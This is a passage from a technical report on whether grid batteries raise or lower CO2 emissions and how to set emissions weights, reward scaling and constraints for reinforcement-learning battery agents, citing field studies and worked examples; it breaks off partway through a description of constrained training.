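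Losses were the main problem for batteries in commercial buildings. Fisher and Apt, in *Emissions and Economics of Behind-the-Meter Electricity Storage*, took a year of readings from 665 commercial and industrial meters in the Carolinas, gave each building a simulated battery with 83% efficiency, and applied electricity tariffs from New York, California and Pennsylvania. The batteries added between 75 and 270 kg of CO2 per MWh delivered. To see how much of such an increase comes from losses, the earlier formula for one trade can be split in two:

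e_m/η − e_n = (e_m − e_n) + e_m(1/η − 1)

The change in emissions caused by a battery has two parts, the effect of timing and the effect of losses. If the marginal emissions rate were a constant 500 kg per MWh, timing would have no effect, but a battery with 83% efficiency would still add about 100 kg for each MWh it delivered. Fisher and Apt found that timing accounted for at most 12% of the net increase in emissions, with the share depending on who owned the battery.

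Changing when batteries charge could still reduce emissions. Under New York's flat tariff, customers had no reason to wait until night, so their batteries recharged in the late afternoon, as soon as the building's demand fell. New York's marginal plants were cleaner after midnight, and when Fisher and Apt replaced the flat price with a cheaper rate for those hours, the batteries' net emissions fell by 18%.

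Wind made a larger difference. Li and colleagues compared two parts of the Midwestern grid that had similar shares of fossil fuels, but wind supplied about 27% of generation in the north and 4% in the centre. They simulated a profit-seeking battery with 88% efficiency at 152 locations, using prices from 2015 to 2018. The battery added 182 kg of CO2 per MWh it supplied in the centre and 102 kg in the north. The increases in CO2, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury were 42% to 64% smaller in the north.

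In the north, wind was often the marginal source at night, when the batteries charged. In the centre, coal covered most of the extra demand at night and gas most of it at the peaks. Two regions make a small sample, and they differ in more than wind, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Batteries still raised emissions in both regions. The northern grid got more than a quarter of its power from wind, but that wasn't enough for maximising profit to cut emissions.

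According to a rough estimate in Hittinger's 2018 slides, storage on grids with little coal, such as California's and New York's, would lower emissions once about 5% of its charging energy came from renewable power that the grid would otherwise have curtailed.

### Reserves that move other plants

A battery that provides frequency regulation can affect emissions while trading almost no energy. Grid operators pay for this service, a reserve of capacity that can adjust its output within seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. The grid operator PJM several times changed how much of this reserve it required. In *Spillovers from ancillary services to wholesale energy markets*, Buchsbaum, Hausman and colleagues (2024) used these changes to estimate how the requirement affected the output of coal and gas plants.

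For every additional 100 MW of required reserve, efficient gas plants generated about 360 MWh more in an hour, and boilers, which mostly burn coal, generated correspondingly less. CO2 emissions fell by 240 tonnes an hour, though alternative versions of the analysis gave reductions of 200 to 370 tonnes. PJM was mostly lowering its requirement in this period, so its changes probably shifted output from gas to coal and raised emissions in the short term.

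The effect is larger than the reserve itself because a plant has to be running to provide it. Suppose a 400 MW gas plant can't run below 200 MW. To offer 50 MW of reserve in both directions, it has to start up and generate at least 250 MW, which reduces other plants' output by the same amount.

Batteries often sell regulation too. If a battery takes over the reserve that a gas plant was providing, the gas plant may shut down and coal plants may supply more of the market. Buchsbaum and colleagues did not measure this for batteries, and the effect would be different on a grid without coal. But the hourly formula would miss any such effect, because it counts only the energy the battery buys and sells.

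### When storage changes which plants get built

All of these rates are calculated with the existing power plants held fixed. Over several years, storage also changes which plants are worth building. Batteries that charge at midday raise the midday price, which makes new solar farms more profitable. When they sell in the evening, they lower the peak price, which makes new gas plants less profitable. On a grid that burns coal at night, batteries that charge at night could help keep coal plants open by raising the night price.

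Bistline and Young, in *Emissions Impacts of Future Battery Storage Deployment on Regional Power Systems*, modelled how storage affects both investment and daily operation, and found that the effect on investment outweighed the other. Storage could still raise or lower emissions, but cuts were more likely where wind and solar were cheap compared with gas. They conclude that studies of operation alone probably underestimate the emissions reductions from storage.

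This objection is serious when Hittinger and Azevedo's result is used to guide storage policy, but weaker when the result is used to measure how a battery would have affected the plants operating at the time. The investment effect also depends on projected costs and policies over many years, which nobody can check against metered data, so Mansfield and colleagues leave the effect out of their Texas study.

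Hancock and Younan-Montgomery include it through a second rate, the build margin, which estimates how a change in demand alters emissions through the plants that companies add or retire. They combine it with the ordinary short-run rate, the operating margin:

combined rate = ω × build margin + (1 − ω) × operating margin

The weight ω is set to 0.5, a default from international guidelines for when a more exact weight is impractical. In Victorville's part of the grid, the operating margin averaged 0.38 tonnes per MWh in 2024, the build margin 0.12 and the combined rate 0.25. The table shows how three ways of running the battery change emissions compared with having no battery.

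| What the schedule optimises | By the short-run rate | By the combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −7,677 t | −7,981 t |
| Short-run emissions | −11,769 t | −6,832 t |
| Combined emissions | −9,343 t | −11,543 t |

The battery that minimised short-run emissions caused more emissions, measured by the combined rate, than the one that ignored emissions. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether an emissions penalty appears to work. For an agent that operates an existing battery, the short-run rate is better supported by evidence, because half of the combined rate depends on a conventional weight and a forecast of construction. A designer could reasonably train on the short-run rate and report both, and should be cautious about any improvement that appears under only one rate.

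The measured effect also depends on the baseline. The study's summary reports that minimising emissions at the average rate would increase atmospheric CO2 by 3,509 tonnes, relative to the revenue-maximising schedule and measured at the combined rate. Compared with no battery, the emissions-minimising schedule avoided 4,472 tonnes at the combined rate. It added emissions only at the short-run rate, by 2,512 tonnes.

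### California and Texas today

California now has 21,112 MW of battery capacity (California Energy Commission, 2026). On many days there is more solar power than the grid can use, so the price falls below zero and the marginal emissions rate falls close to zero. The cheapest time to charge is then also the cleanest. This is why the simulated Victorville battery cut emissions by about 70 kg per MWh sold, measured at the short-run marginal rate, even though its only objective was revenue.

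The simulation assumed perfect knowledge of the day's prices. The real battery, which started up in May 2024 and could charge only from the solar farm beside it, avoided fewer emissions than the simulated one. Hancock and Younan-Montgomery report that it avoided 1,081 tonnes in seven months, although their separate figures for charging and discharging imply 1,441.

It would also be wrong to multiply the result by the size of the fleet, because a marginal rate describes the effect of a small change and California's batteries are now a large one. Butters, Dorsey and Gowrisankaran (2021), in *Soaking Up the Sun*, estimate that the first 5,000 MWh of storage in California would lower wholesale prices by 5.6%, while doubling a fleet of 25,000 MWh would lower them by only another 2.6%. The effect on emissions probably shrinks in a similar way, because batteries use up the surplus solar power and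 displace the most expensive gas first.

California subsidises customers' batteries. In the programme's first year, the batteries raised emissions because their owners ran them to save money. The regulator then published a live marginal emissions signal with a forecast, and tied part of the subsidy to emissions. WattTime reports that the batteries went from a net increase in emissions to a significant net decrease between 2018 and 2022. It credits the signal, but California was also adding solar power in those years, which would have made some of the charging cleaner anyway.

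Profit and emissions goals still conflicted in Texas in 2023. Mansfield and colleagues examined a year of actual operation at 65 batteries with a combined capacity of 2,316 MW. Sixty of them raised emissions, and together the 65 added 74,737 tonnes. Prices and marginal emission rates were only loosely correlated (0.46). Tierra Climate sells contracts that pay batteries to avoid emissions, so it benefits from a finding that batteries need such contracts.

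The larger problem with this result is that it omits how batteries affect other plants' operation when they provide reserves and similar services. These services earned Texas batteries 85% of their revenue in 2023, but the study counts only the energy the batteries used to provide them. Buchsbaum and colleagues' findings in PJM suggest that the omitted effect could be large, and whether it raises or lowers emissions in Texas is unknown.

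The Texas market has also changed since. By mid-2025 it had 14.2 GW of batteries, more than any other American grid, according to S&P Global's *ERCOT surpasses CAISO in Q2 for most operating battery storage capacity* (2025). Jackson and Robinson (2026), in *Unlocking Capital for Energy Storage*, describe reserve markets with so many batteries that income from reserves has eroded, and many Texas batteries now depend on arbitrage for income. Demand set new records in the summer of 2026, but the added solar and storage kept prices low and stable, as Wamsted and Feaster (2026) report in *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low*.

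More midday solar should make charging cleaner, and less reserve work gives batteries one less reason to charge at dirty times. Both changes suggest lower emissions than in 2023, but none of these market reports measures emissions. However, in a simulation using the Texas batteries of 2024, *On Locational Marginal Emissions in Electricity Markets* found that storage evened out the marginal emissions rate over the day, which leaves each additional battery a smaller gap between clean and dirty hours to exploit.

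The most direct recent evidence is a field trial in which Tierra Climate ran a 100 MW Texas battery mainly to reduce emissions from October to December 2025. Latitude Media reports that the battery avoided up to 1,444 tonnes of emissions and lost around $300,000 in income. The baseline was a simulation of the same battery trading for profit, so the trial shows that an operator can steer a real battery by forecast emissions, but not whether a profit-seeking battery in Texas now raises or lowers emissions.

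### What to log

To measure the emissions a trained agent causes, a designer should record the energy it buys and sells in each hour, or in each market interval if that is shorter. The designer should store these readings separately from any emissions figure, so that an analyst can recalculate the total when better emission rates become available. The log should also include the agent's commitments to provide reserves, because the energy readings don't show them.

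The log should list the marginal emissions rate beside each reading, with the rate's source, its location and whether it includes a build margin. It should include both the forecast rate that the agent acted on and the revised rate published later. If a trade raised emissions, comparing the two rates can help show whether the forecast was wrong or the reward made the trade worthwhile despite the added emissions.

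Each rate also needs a range. The table shows two invented trades, with the plausible range in brackets. In each trade, the agent buys 10 MWh and sells 9.

| Trade | Rate when buying (t/MWh) | Rate when selling (t/MWh) | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on coal, displace gas | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95) | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.50) | +5.4 t (+3.5 to +6.3) |
| Charge on efficient gas, displace older gas | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.44) | 0.46 (0.42 to 0.50) | −0.1 t (−0.9 to +0.6) |

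The coal trade raises emissions at every value in its range. The gas trade could have raised or lowered them, and even a thousand similar trades would not show which if all their rates shared the same error.

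## Setting the weight on emissions in the reward

A designer who can estimate the tonnes of CO2 that each trade adds or avoids can include a price per tonne in the reward. This price is the emissions weight, and it determines which trades the agent gives up. In a simple market, the designer can calculate its effect before training. Results with trained agents have been less orderly.

### The battery reward in SustainGym

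Yeh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SustainGym*, built five simulated energy problems for testing reinforcement-learning agents. In one of them, an agent runs an 80 MWh battery for a day and bids every five minutes into a market with 33 fuel-burning generators. After each step it receives

r = p·x + w·m·x − c

Here x is the energy sold in MWh, which is negative when the battery buys. The price p is in dollars per MWh, m is the marginal emissions rate, w is the emissions weight, and c is a charge applied only at the end of the day.

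The revenue term, p·x, is −40 when the battery buys 1 MWh at $40 and +60 when it sells 1 MWh at $60. Under the carbon term, w·m·x, the agent likewise loses w dollars for each tonne its purchases add and gains w dollars for each tonne its sales avoid. Without the credit for sales, every trade would count as harmful, including those that replace coal power with wind power.

The sign of the carbon term is easy to get wrong. Arciniegas and Hittinger's *Tradeoffs between revenue and emissions in energy storage operation* uses a similar objective and also counts sales as positive, but its printed formula subtracts the carbon term. Taken literally, the formula would reward the battery for raising emissions. Emissions fall in the paper's results as the weight rises, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

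The charge c gives the agent a reason to return the battery to its starting level. The battery starts half full, with 40 MWh left over from the day before. Without the charge, the agent could sell all of it and never replace it. At $60 per MWh, and after a 5% loss on discharging, the sale would bring in $2,280 that the battery didn't earn by trading. The agent would also collect a carbon credit for this energy, even though the emissions from charging it occurred before the day began.

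Mismatched units can make the emissions penalty wrong by a factor of 1,000. Yeh and colleagues give emission rates in kilograms per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and the carbon price in dollars per kilogram, but measure the battery's trades in megawatt-hours (MWh). A carbon price of $30 a tonne is $0.03 per kilogram. For a 1 MWh trade at 0.4 kg per kWh, multiplying the three numbers gives a penalty of 1.2 cents instead of the correct $12. The software's documentation, *ElectricityMarketEnv*, gives the rate in kilograms per MWh, which produces $12. But a designer who then enters the weight as 30, the price per tonne, instead of 0.03 gets a penalty of $12,000. Calculating the penalty for one trade by hand catches both errors.

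Because both terms contain x, a designer can also write the reward as (p + w·m)·x − c. The agent therefore trades as if the price in each hour were p + w·m. When the marginal plant is dirty, charging becomes more expensive and selling more rewarding. The agent needs some information about m to do this, so its state includes the last known emissions rate and a forecast for the next three hours. That forecast is short for a battery that charges at noon and sells in the evening.

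The simulation is little help in choosing the weight. Its prices come from a standard test grid and its emission rates from Californian records, so the relationship between price and emissions doesn't match that of any real market. Yeh and colleagues also report only the total return and don't try a range of carbon prices.

### An exchange rate between tonnes and money

The weight converts tonnes of emissions into money so that the reward can combine them with revenue. With a weight of €50 per tonne, an agent that has learned the best policy gives up to €50 of profit to avoid emitting a tonne. A designer can therefore base the weight on an estimate of the damage a tonne does or on what the owner is willing to pay to avoid it. If the electricity price already includes a carbon levy, the reward may penalize the same emissions twice.

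Many designers choose the weight by trial and error. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) combines penalties for emissions, wasted renewable energy and undercharged cars. In its example, the agent loses 50 points for each unused kWh of renewable energy. The researchers tried several sets of weights and kept the one with the most balanced results. This may produce a good charging policy, but the points have no monetary value, so an owner can't tell whether the reward prices a tonne of carbon dioxide at €5 or €500.

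The penalty lowers the agent's reward, but the owner never pays it. If the weight rises from €10 to €20 and the agent keeps making the same polluting trades, its reward falls even though its revenue and emissions haven't changed. A designer who compares weights should therefore record revenue and emissions separately.

### The break-even weight

Take the earlier trade in which a battery with 90% efficiency charges on coal at €40 and displaces gas at €60. Each MWh sold earns €15.56 and adds 0.6 tonnes of CO2. With an emissions weight of w, the reward is

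15.56 − 0.6w

This reaches zero at 15.56/0.6, or about €26 a tonne.

| Emissions weight (€ per tonne) | Reward from trading | Best action | Profit | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €15.56 | trade | €15.56 | +0.6 t |
| 10 | €9.56 | trade | €15.56 | +0.6 t |
| 25 | €0.56 | trade | €15.56 | +0.6 t |
| 30 | −€2.44 | wait | €0 | 0 t |

The penalty lowers the agent's reward without changing its behavior until the weight passes break-even, when the agent stops making the trade altogether. A designer who tried only weights of €5, €10 and €20 would conclude that the penalty doesn't work, and one who tried only €50 and €100 would find no difference between them.

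In the notation of the earlier test, the break-even weight for a trade that raises emissions is

w* = (c_n − c_m/η) / (e_m/η − e_n)

Operating costs reduce the profit from the trade, so a lower weight is enough to stop it. Errors in the emission rates also change the weight needed. If the coal plant actually emitted 0.8 tonnes per MWh, the break-even weight would be about €32.

The same formula gives the weight at which an agent starts to make trades that cut emissions but lose money. Suppose the battery can charge on gas at €56 per MWh and displace coal at €60 per MWh. After energy losses, each MWh sold loses €2.22 but avoids 0.46 tonnes of emissions. A profit-only agent would never make this trade, but an agent with a weight above about €5 per tonne would.

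A real battery trades at many price gaps, each with its own break-even weight. Suppose coal always costs €40 in charging hours, and gas costs €47, €50, €54, €60 or €75 in selling hours, depending on the day. The battery sells 1,000 MWh a year at each of the five gas prices.

| Emissions weight (€ per tonne) | Gas prices at which it still trades | Profit per year | Added emissions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
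| 0 | all five | €63,800 | 3,000 t |
| 5 | €50 and above | €61,200 | 2,400 t |
| 10 | €54 and above | €55,700 | 1,800 t |
| 20 | €60 and above | €46,100 | 1,200 t |
| 30 | €75 only | €30,600 | 600 t |
| 60 | none | €0 | 0 t |

Each trade still stops abruptly, but the yearly totals now fall in steps. With hundreds of different price gaps, the steps would merge into a nearly smooth curve. The cheapest reductions come first. Avoiding the first 600 tonnes costs 4% of the profit, and avoiding the last 600 costs 48%.

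### What the best schedules give up

Arciniegas and Hittinger found a curve of this shape using real electricity prices and marginal emission rates from 2014 for 22 regions of the United States. They modelled a 100 MWh store with 75% efficiency in each region and used linear programming to find the exact optimal schedule for the year at each of 21 weights between $0 and $1 million a tonne. In many regions, storage could cause 25% to 50% less CO2 while losing only 1% to 5% of revenue.

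Comparing three regions shows how much the result depends on the grid. The weight here is $36 a tonne, which was a US government estimate at the time of the damage done by each tonne of emissions.

| Region | Reduction in storage-induced emissions | Revenue given up per year |
|---|---|---|
| California | 70% | $20,000 |
| Upstate New York | 56% | $30,000 |
| Texas | 30% | $85,000 |

The loss was below 3% of revenue in California and upstate New York, but 11% in Texas. The store in Texas also avoided more than 2,500 tonnes of emissions, because emission rates there varied widely over the day.

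The five-price example leaves out one reason the first reductions cost so little profit. A battery can often move a trade to another hour with a similar price and a cleaner marginal plant. At low weights, storage in the study mostly shifted its trades in this way. At high weights, it ran out of suitable hours and traded less, in some regions shutting down for a whole season. Shifting trades worked best where both prices and emission rates varied a lot.

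In *Carbon-aware Market Participation for Building Energy Management Systems*, Cho, Chehade and colleagues (2026) calculated schedules for a building with a battery and some flexible demand, using ten days of data from the PJM grid. With no weight on carbon, the building emitted 20.4 tonnes a day, more than it did without any control, at a cost of $653. A weight of $30 a tonne reduced emissions by 22.5%, to 15.8 tonnes, and raised the cost by 1.7%, to $664. A weight of $10 a tonne was enough for most of that reduction.

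That percentage isn't comparable with the American storage results. Cho and colleagues measure the reduction against all of the building's emissions, whereas Arciniegas and Hittinger measure it against only the extra emissions that storage causes. Cho and colleagues also model the building's battery as losing no energy, which understates the cost of moving demand between hours.

Both studies calculate these schedules with the prices already known, instead of training an agent. Their results therefore show what is achievable at a given weight, and a learned policy will usually do worse.

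They do suggest a check for trained agents. If a policy is the best one for weight w, its profit minus w times its emissions must be at least as high as that of any other policy, including the one that maximises profit. Rearranging gives

profit given up ≤ w × tonnes avoided

Avoiding more than 2,500 tonnes of emissions cost the Texan store $85,000 in profit, or less than $34 a tonne, which is just within its weight of $36. The cost for the building was about $2.40 a tonne. If an agent with a weight of $36 gives up $60 for each tonne it avoids, it hasn't found the best policy for its reward, and changing the weight won't correct that.

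### What weights did to trained agents

Trained agents can produce the expected trade-off between profit and emissions. In *Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition* (2026), researchers used deep Q-learning to train an investment agent fifteen times with different weights on profit, the social cost of CO2 and a third objective. Runs with higher profits generally had higher emissions, though the relationship wasn't linear and the outcome for each set of weights was uncertain.

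A study of home batteries found something much stranger. Nweye, Sankaranarayanan and Nagy (2023), in *MERLIN*, simulated 17 homes in Fontana, California, and gave each a 6.4 kWh battery with its own agent. All the homes had solar panels, though one home's panels generated nothing. The core of the reward is a penalty on

w₁·C + w₂·G

where C is the cost of the electricity a home takes from the grid, G is the emissions from that electricity, and the two weights add up to 1. To choose the weights, the researchers ran a grid search, which tries every combination on a list, using six of the homes and three random starting points for each combination.

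The search selected a weight of 1 on cost and 0 on carbon. Agents trained with these weights reduced costs by 22.2% and emissions by 13.5% compared with homes without batteries. These weights gave the lowest emissions and the lowest average of the cost and emissions scores. Nweye and colleagues report that moving weight from carbon to cost improved both scores.

The cost reward also reduced emissions because cost and emissions were correlated. Electricity cost about 50 cents per kWh between 4 and 9 p.m. and about 20 cents at other times. A home that stored solar power at midday and used it in the evening bought less from the grid, which lowered both scores. It also helped that exported solar power earned no credit in either score. Exports can reduce emissions elsewhere, though, so part of the 13.5% reduction may have replaced reductions that the study didn't count.

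Correlation can't explain why putting weight on carbon made emissions worse. If the reward matched the emissions score and training found the best policy, an agent with all its weight on carbon would emit no more than any other agent.

The reward didn't match the score, which may be part of the explanation. It multiplied the penalty by a factor that depended on the battery's charge level, and it also penalised exports, which didn't count towards the emissions score. Units may have mattered as well. If the reward used dollars and kilograms directly, equal weights would value CO2 at $1 per kilogram, or $1,000 a tonne, and weights of 0.9 on profit and 0.1 on emissions would value it at $111 a tonne.

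Imperfect training is the other likely cause. The evening price was more than double the price at other times, which gives an agent a strong signal to learn from, and there were only three runs per combination. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a linear programme for the same homes could do so by calculating the lowest possible emissions and showing how far the carbon-weighted agents fell short. Until then, the result is a poor reason to leave carbon out of a reward.

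Nweye and Nagy (2024), in *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings*, trained separate agents on cost and on emissions, so they didn't need to set a weight. They used a simulated house in Austin, Texas, with solar panels and a 4 kWh battery. Each hour, one agent's reward was minus the cost of the electricity the house bought, and the other's was minus the emissions from that electricity. The agents trained on 13 days of June 2018 and ran for the remaining 17.

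The cost-trained agent saved 83 cents, or 6.7%, compared with the same house without battery control. The emissions-trained agent did not reduce emissions, and when it also controlled a hot-water tank, emissions rose by about 3%. A schedule written by hand did slightly better.

Nweye and Nagy blame weak signals in both prices and carbon. This explanation is more convincing for carbon, whose rate varied by less than 1%, than for prices, which doubled on weekday afternoons. With a flat emissions rate, the best policy for cutting emissions would use the battery for little except storing surplus solar power, so no weight could have reduced emissions much. The rate was also a grid average calculated from the mix of fuels, so even a measured saving wouldn't have shown that power plants emitted less.

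But a flat signal doesn't explain a 3% increase, since an agent that did nothing would have avoided it. The agent kept sending discharge commands for almost four days after the battery was empty, which suggests that it had learned little. These commands had no effect, and the reward didn't penalise them.

Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that training can reverse the expected effect of a reward. An agent controlled the house's heat pump and received a penalty for the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. To save electricity, the researchers tripled the penalty for overcooling. Consumption fell by 3%, but discomfort fell too. The original reward measured only discomfort, so an agent trained perfectly for the test days would already have minimized it. The improvement must therefore come from imperfect training or from differences between the training days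 and the test days. Before concluding that a weight has a strange effect, a designer should repeat the training several times and compare the results with a calculated optimum.

### Scaling the reward

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. An agent whose reward is in thousands of euros has the same best schedule as one whose reward is in euros, but it may train very differently.

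*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that turned out better than expected. The size of each adjustment depends on how much better the action was, in units of reward. If these differences are very large, one update can change the policy too much, and if they are tiny, the policy hardly changes.

Changing the emissions weight also changes the size of the reward. The coal trade is worth €9.56 per MWh sold with a weight of €10, and −€584 with a weight of €1,000. An agent trained with the higher weight may behave differently because emissions count for more, or because its updates have become unstable. These two effects are hard to tell apart when comparing weights.

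The usual remedy is to normalise the returns by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Returns of 100, 200 and 300 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do returns of 200, 400 and 600. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that standard policy-gradient training with normalised returns is unaffected when a designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or adds a constant at every step. The proof covers episodes of a fixed length, such as one day of operating a battery. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, normalising within small batches can add noise in practice, because a small batch gives poor estimates of the average and standard deviation.

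The designer should normalise only after combining revenue and emissions. Suppose daily revenue has a standard deviation of €400 and daily emissions have a standard deviation of 8 tonnes. If the designer divides each by its own standard deviation and gives them equal weight, a tonne of emissions offsets 400/8, or €50, of revenue in the reward. If prices become more volatile and the standard deviation of revenue rises to €800, a tonne offsets €100, even though nobody has changed the estimate of climate damage.

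The benefit of scaling the reward depends on the learning algorithm. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust the settings of a search program. For a variant of deep Q-learning, scaling the reward by the size of the problem raised a measure of how often training found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29. However, the best policies came early, and performance later became erratic. A later version of the study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), found that normalising the reward helped a policy-gradient method far less. These experiments did not involve batteries, but they suggest testing the scale separately for each algorithm and saving policies throughout training.

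### Subtracting the average price

A battery's reward is also difficult to learn from because buying brings an immediate loss, and the profit arrives only when the battery sells, perhaps many hours later. Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent with the plain revenue reward became too cautious. They replaced the price p with p − a, where a is a moving average of past prices. If the average is €50, buying 1 MWh at €40 earns an immediate reward of 10, and selling it at €60 earns another 10. The total still equals the €20 profit, but the agent no longer has to wait to learn that the purchase was good.

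On artificial prices, the new reward led to 166% more profit. On 2016 prices from New England, the agent with the plain reward made no profit, while the agent with the new reward earned money steadily.

For this to be only an aid to learning, the subtraction must leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose that a is fixed, the battery loses no energy, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. Over a day, the new rewards add up to

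Σ(p − a)x = Σpx − aΣx

The first sum on the right is the profit. The second, Σx, is the energy sold minus the energy bought, which equals the drop in stored energy. If every policy must end the day at the same charge level, aΣx is the same for all of them, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the final level is free, the new reward includes leftover energy valued at the average price, which changes the best policy.

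This result does not hold when the battery loses energy. With 90% efficiency, the battery sells 0.9 MWh for each MWh it buys, so Σx is −0.1 for each MWh bought, even if the battery ends where it started. At an average price of €50, the agent receives a bonus of €5 for every MWh it buys. Suppose it buys 1 MWh at €48 and sells 0.9 MWh at €51. It loses €2.10, but its reward is +2.90. The reward was meant to speed up learning, but here it encourages a losing trade, and the extra energy losses may also raise emissions. Wang and Zhang left losses out of both rewards, so their agents would overvalue narrow price gaps with either one.

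A moving average causes a different problem. Suppose a lossless battery buys at €38 when the average is €40, and sells at €58 after the average has risen to €60. The trade earns €20, but the rewards are +2 for buying and −2 for selling, which sum to zero, so the agent learns that the trade is worthless.

Discounting also affects the two rewards differently. Wang and Zhang's settings appear to include a discount factor of 0.9 an hour, at which revenue ten hours away counts for 35% of its value. Under the plain reward, buying at $50 would pay only if the later price exceeded $143. The plain agent's caution may therefore have been partly correct for the reward it had, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from easier learning. SustainGym's default factor of 0.9999 per five-minute step avoids most of this problem, because revenue ten hours away keeps almost 99%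 of its value.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more reliable way to give early feedback, based on an older rule by Ng and colleagues. The designer assigns each state a value, called its potential, and after each step adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here Φ(s) is the potential before the step, Φ(s′) is the potential after it, and γ is the agent's discount factor. Over an episode, the potentials in between cancel out, leaving only the first and the last. The first is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. If the designer also sets the last to zero, the added rewards cannot change the ranking of policies.

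For a battery, the potential can be the stored energy multiplied by the estimated value of each MWh. Buying energy then earns an immediate credit, as in Wang and Zhang's reward, but energy lost in charging earns nothing. When the estimated value changes, the rule revalues all the stored energy, which solves the problem with the moving average.

Poorly designed bonuses can change an agent's goal. Mannion and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination received extra reward for staying balanced, and learned to ride in circles to collect it. In their own tests, on a simulated submarine that trades travel time against treasure, a good potential function sped up learning and a bad one slowed it down, but neither changed the final policies.

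Mannion and colleagues extend the proof to rewards with several objectives, including weighted sums, so a designer can include the emissions weight in the potential. With an average price of €50 per MWh, an average marginal rate of 0.5 tonnes per MWh and a weight of €30 a tonne, each MWh that the battery could deliver has a potential of €65. A poor estimate may lengthen training, but the agent still trades off emissions against profit at €30 a tonne.

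## Weighted sums, emission caps and strict priorities

With a fixed emissions weight, the designer sets the price of a tonne of CO2, and training determines how many tonnes the agent emits. The designer can instead cap emissions, rank one objective strictly above the other, or train a policy that accepts any weight and let the battery's operator choose it. Some of these methods can produce policies that no fixed weight would produce.

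### A policy that no weight selects

Suppose a battery's owner pays €10 for cooling and supervision each day the battery runs. The owner can choose among three policies. Policy A makes every profitable trade, B makes half of them, and C leaves the battery switched off.

| Policy | Profit (€ per day) | Added emissions (tonnes per day) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 45 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

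A's trades bring in €110 before the fixed cost, and B's bring in €55. These profits are unrealistically low for so much CO2, but they keep the arithmetic simple. All three policies are on the Pareto front, because none of them matches another on both profit and emissions. A weighted sum scores each policy as its profit minus the weight times its emissions:

| Weight (€ per tonne) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best policy |
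|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | A |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 1.00 | 0 | −5 | 0 | A or C |
| 1.10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | C |
| 1.50 | −50 | −30 | 0 | C |

B beats C only at weights below €0.90, and it beats A only at weights above €1.10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so tuning the weight will never produce B.

Moving from A to B costs €1.10 per tonne avoided, and moving from B to C costs only €0.90. Any weight high enough to justify the first move also justifies the second, so no weight selects B. In the first section's table of four policies, the second cut cost more per tonne than the first, so any weight between the two costs selected the middle policy. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limit is general, and that no set of weights selects the policies where the Pareto front curves inward.

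Dents in the Pareto front come from fixed costs and all-or-nothing choices. If a battery can trade any amount and has no fixed costs, its owner can blend half of one schedule with half of another and get results halfway between the two, so the front has no dents. Arciniegas and Hittinger calculated schedules for this kind of battery, so their weighted sums missed little of the front.

If the owner values every tonne of emissions at the same price, B is never the best choice, whatever that price is. Missing B therefore matters only to an owner who wants something else, such as a limit on emissions.

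### Coin tosses and single days

Suppose the owner caps emissions at 50 tonnes a day. A exceeds the cap, and B earns more than C, so B is the best choice under the cap if the policy has to be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation.

An owner who accepts some randomness can toss a coin each morning to choose between A and C. Expected profit is then €50 and expected emissions are 50 tonnes. That is €5 more than B earns for the same emissions, because the owner pays the fixed cost on only half the days. The toss has to happen once a day, because an agent that tossed a coin every hour would run for part of almost every day and pay the €10 fixed cost on nearly all of them.

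For CO2, this mixing is usually acceptable because the damage depends on the total that builds up in the atmosphere over years. With daily tosses, emissions would average 18,250 tonnes a year, and in about 95% of years the total would be within roughly 10% of that. Alternating between A and C would give exactly the same average without the randomness. But mixing is a poor choice if the cap applies to each day separately, or if the harm is local and sudden. A hundred units of smoke on one day may harm the neighbours more than fifty units on each of two days. Tossing the coin only once, when the battery starts up, is also a poor choice because the battery would then emit either nothing or twice the cap for its whole life.

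Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who wants to balance aims such as travel time and cost. The commuter may care about the balance on average over many trips or on every trip, and the two cases need different methods. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, define both cases with a utility function, which converts the results on all objectives into a single number for how much a person values them. The designer applies the function to the average results in the first case, and in the second applies it to each run and then averages the utilities.

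The order matters when the utility function is not a weighted sum. Suppose damage grows with the square of a day's emissions, so that utility is profit − emissions²/100.

| Policy | Utility of the average results | Average utility of each day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 25 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best option by one measure and ties for the worst by the other. With a weighted sum, the two columns would be identical. One battery's emissions are tiny compared with the CO2 already in the atmosphere, so the damage they do is very nearly proportional to the tonnes emitted. The designer of a CO2 penalty can therefore mostly ignore the difference between the two measures, but it matters for daily caps and local pollution.

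### Learning a carbon price from a cap

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises expected profit while keeping expected emissions at or below a cap. A common method adds a multiplier, λ, measured in euros per tonne, and adjusts it during training:

1. Choose the cap, d, and start with λ at zero.
2. Train the agent for a while on the reward profit − λ × emissions.
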